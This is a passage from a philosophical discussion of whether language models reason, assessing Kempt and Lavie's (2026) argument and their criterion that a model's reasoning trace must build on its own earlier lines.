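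Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go furthest in relaxing the conditions. They accept that models lack understanding in the philosophically demanding sense, but still count what models do as a limited form of reasoning, because models imitate thinking out loud, test the results and build on them. They also argue that people who think of models as "stochastic parrots" will underestimate the risks. That is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether models reason. Their requirement that a model build on its own text is a better part of their case, since some traces would fail it. If a model would have written "so n is not odd" on line 3 whatever line 2 contained, it wasn't building on line 2, and neither Broome nor Kempt and Lavie would have grounds to call line 3 reasoning from line 2.
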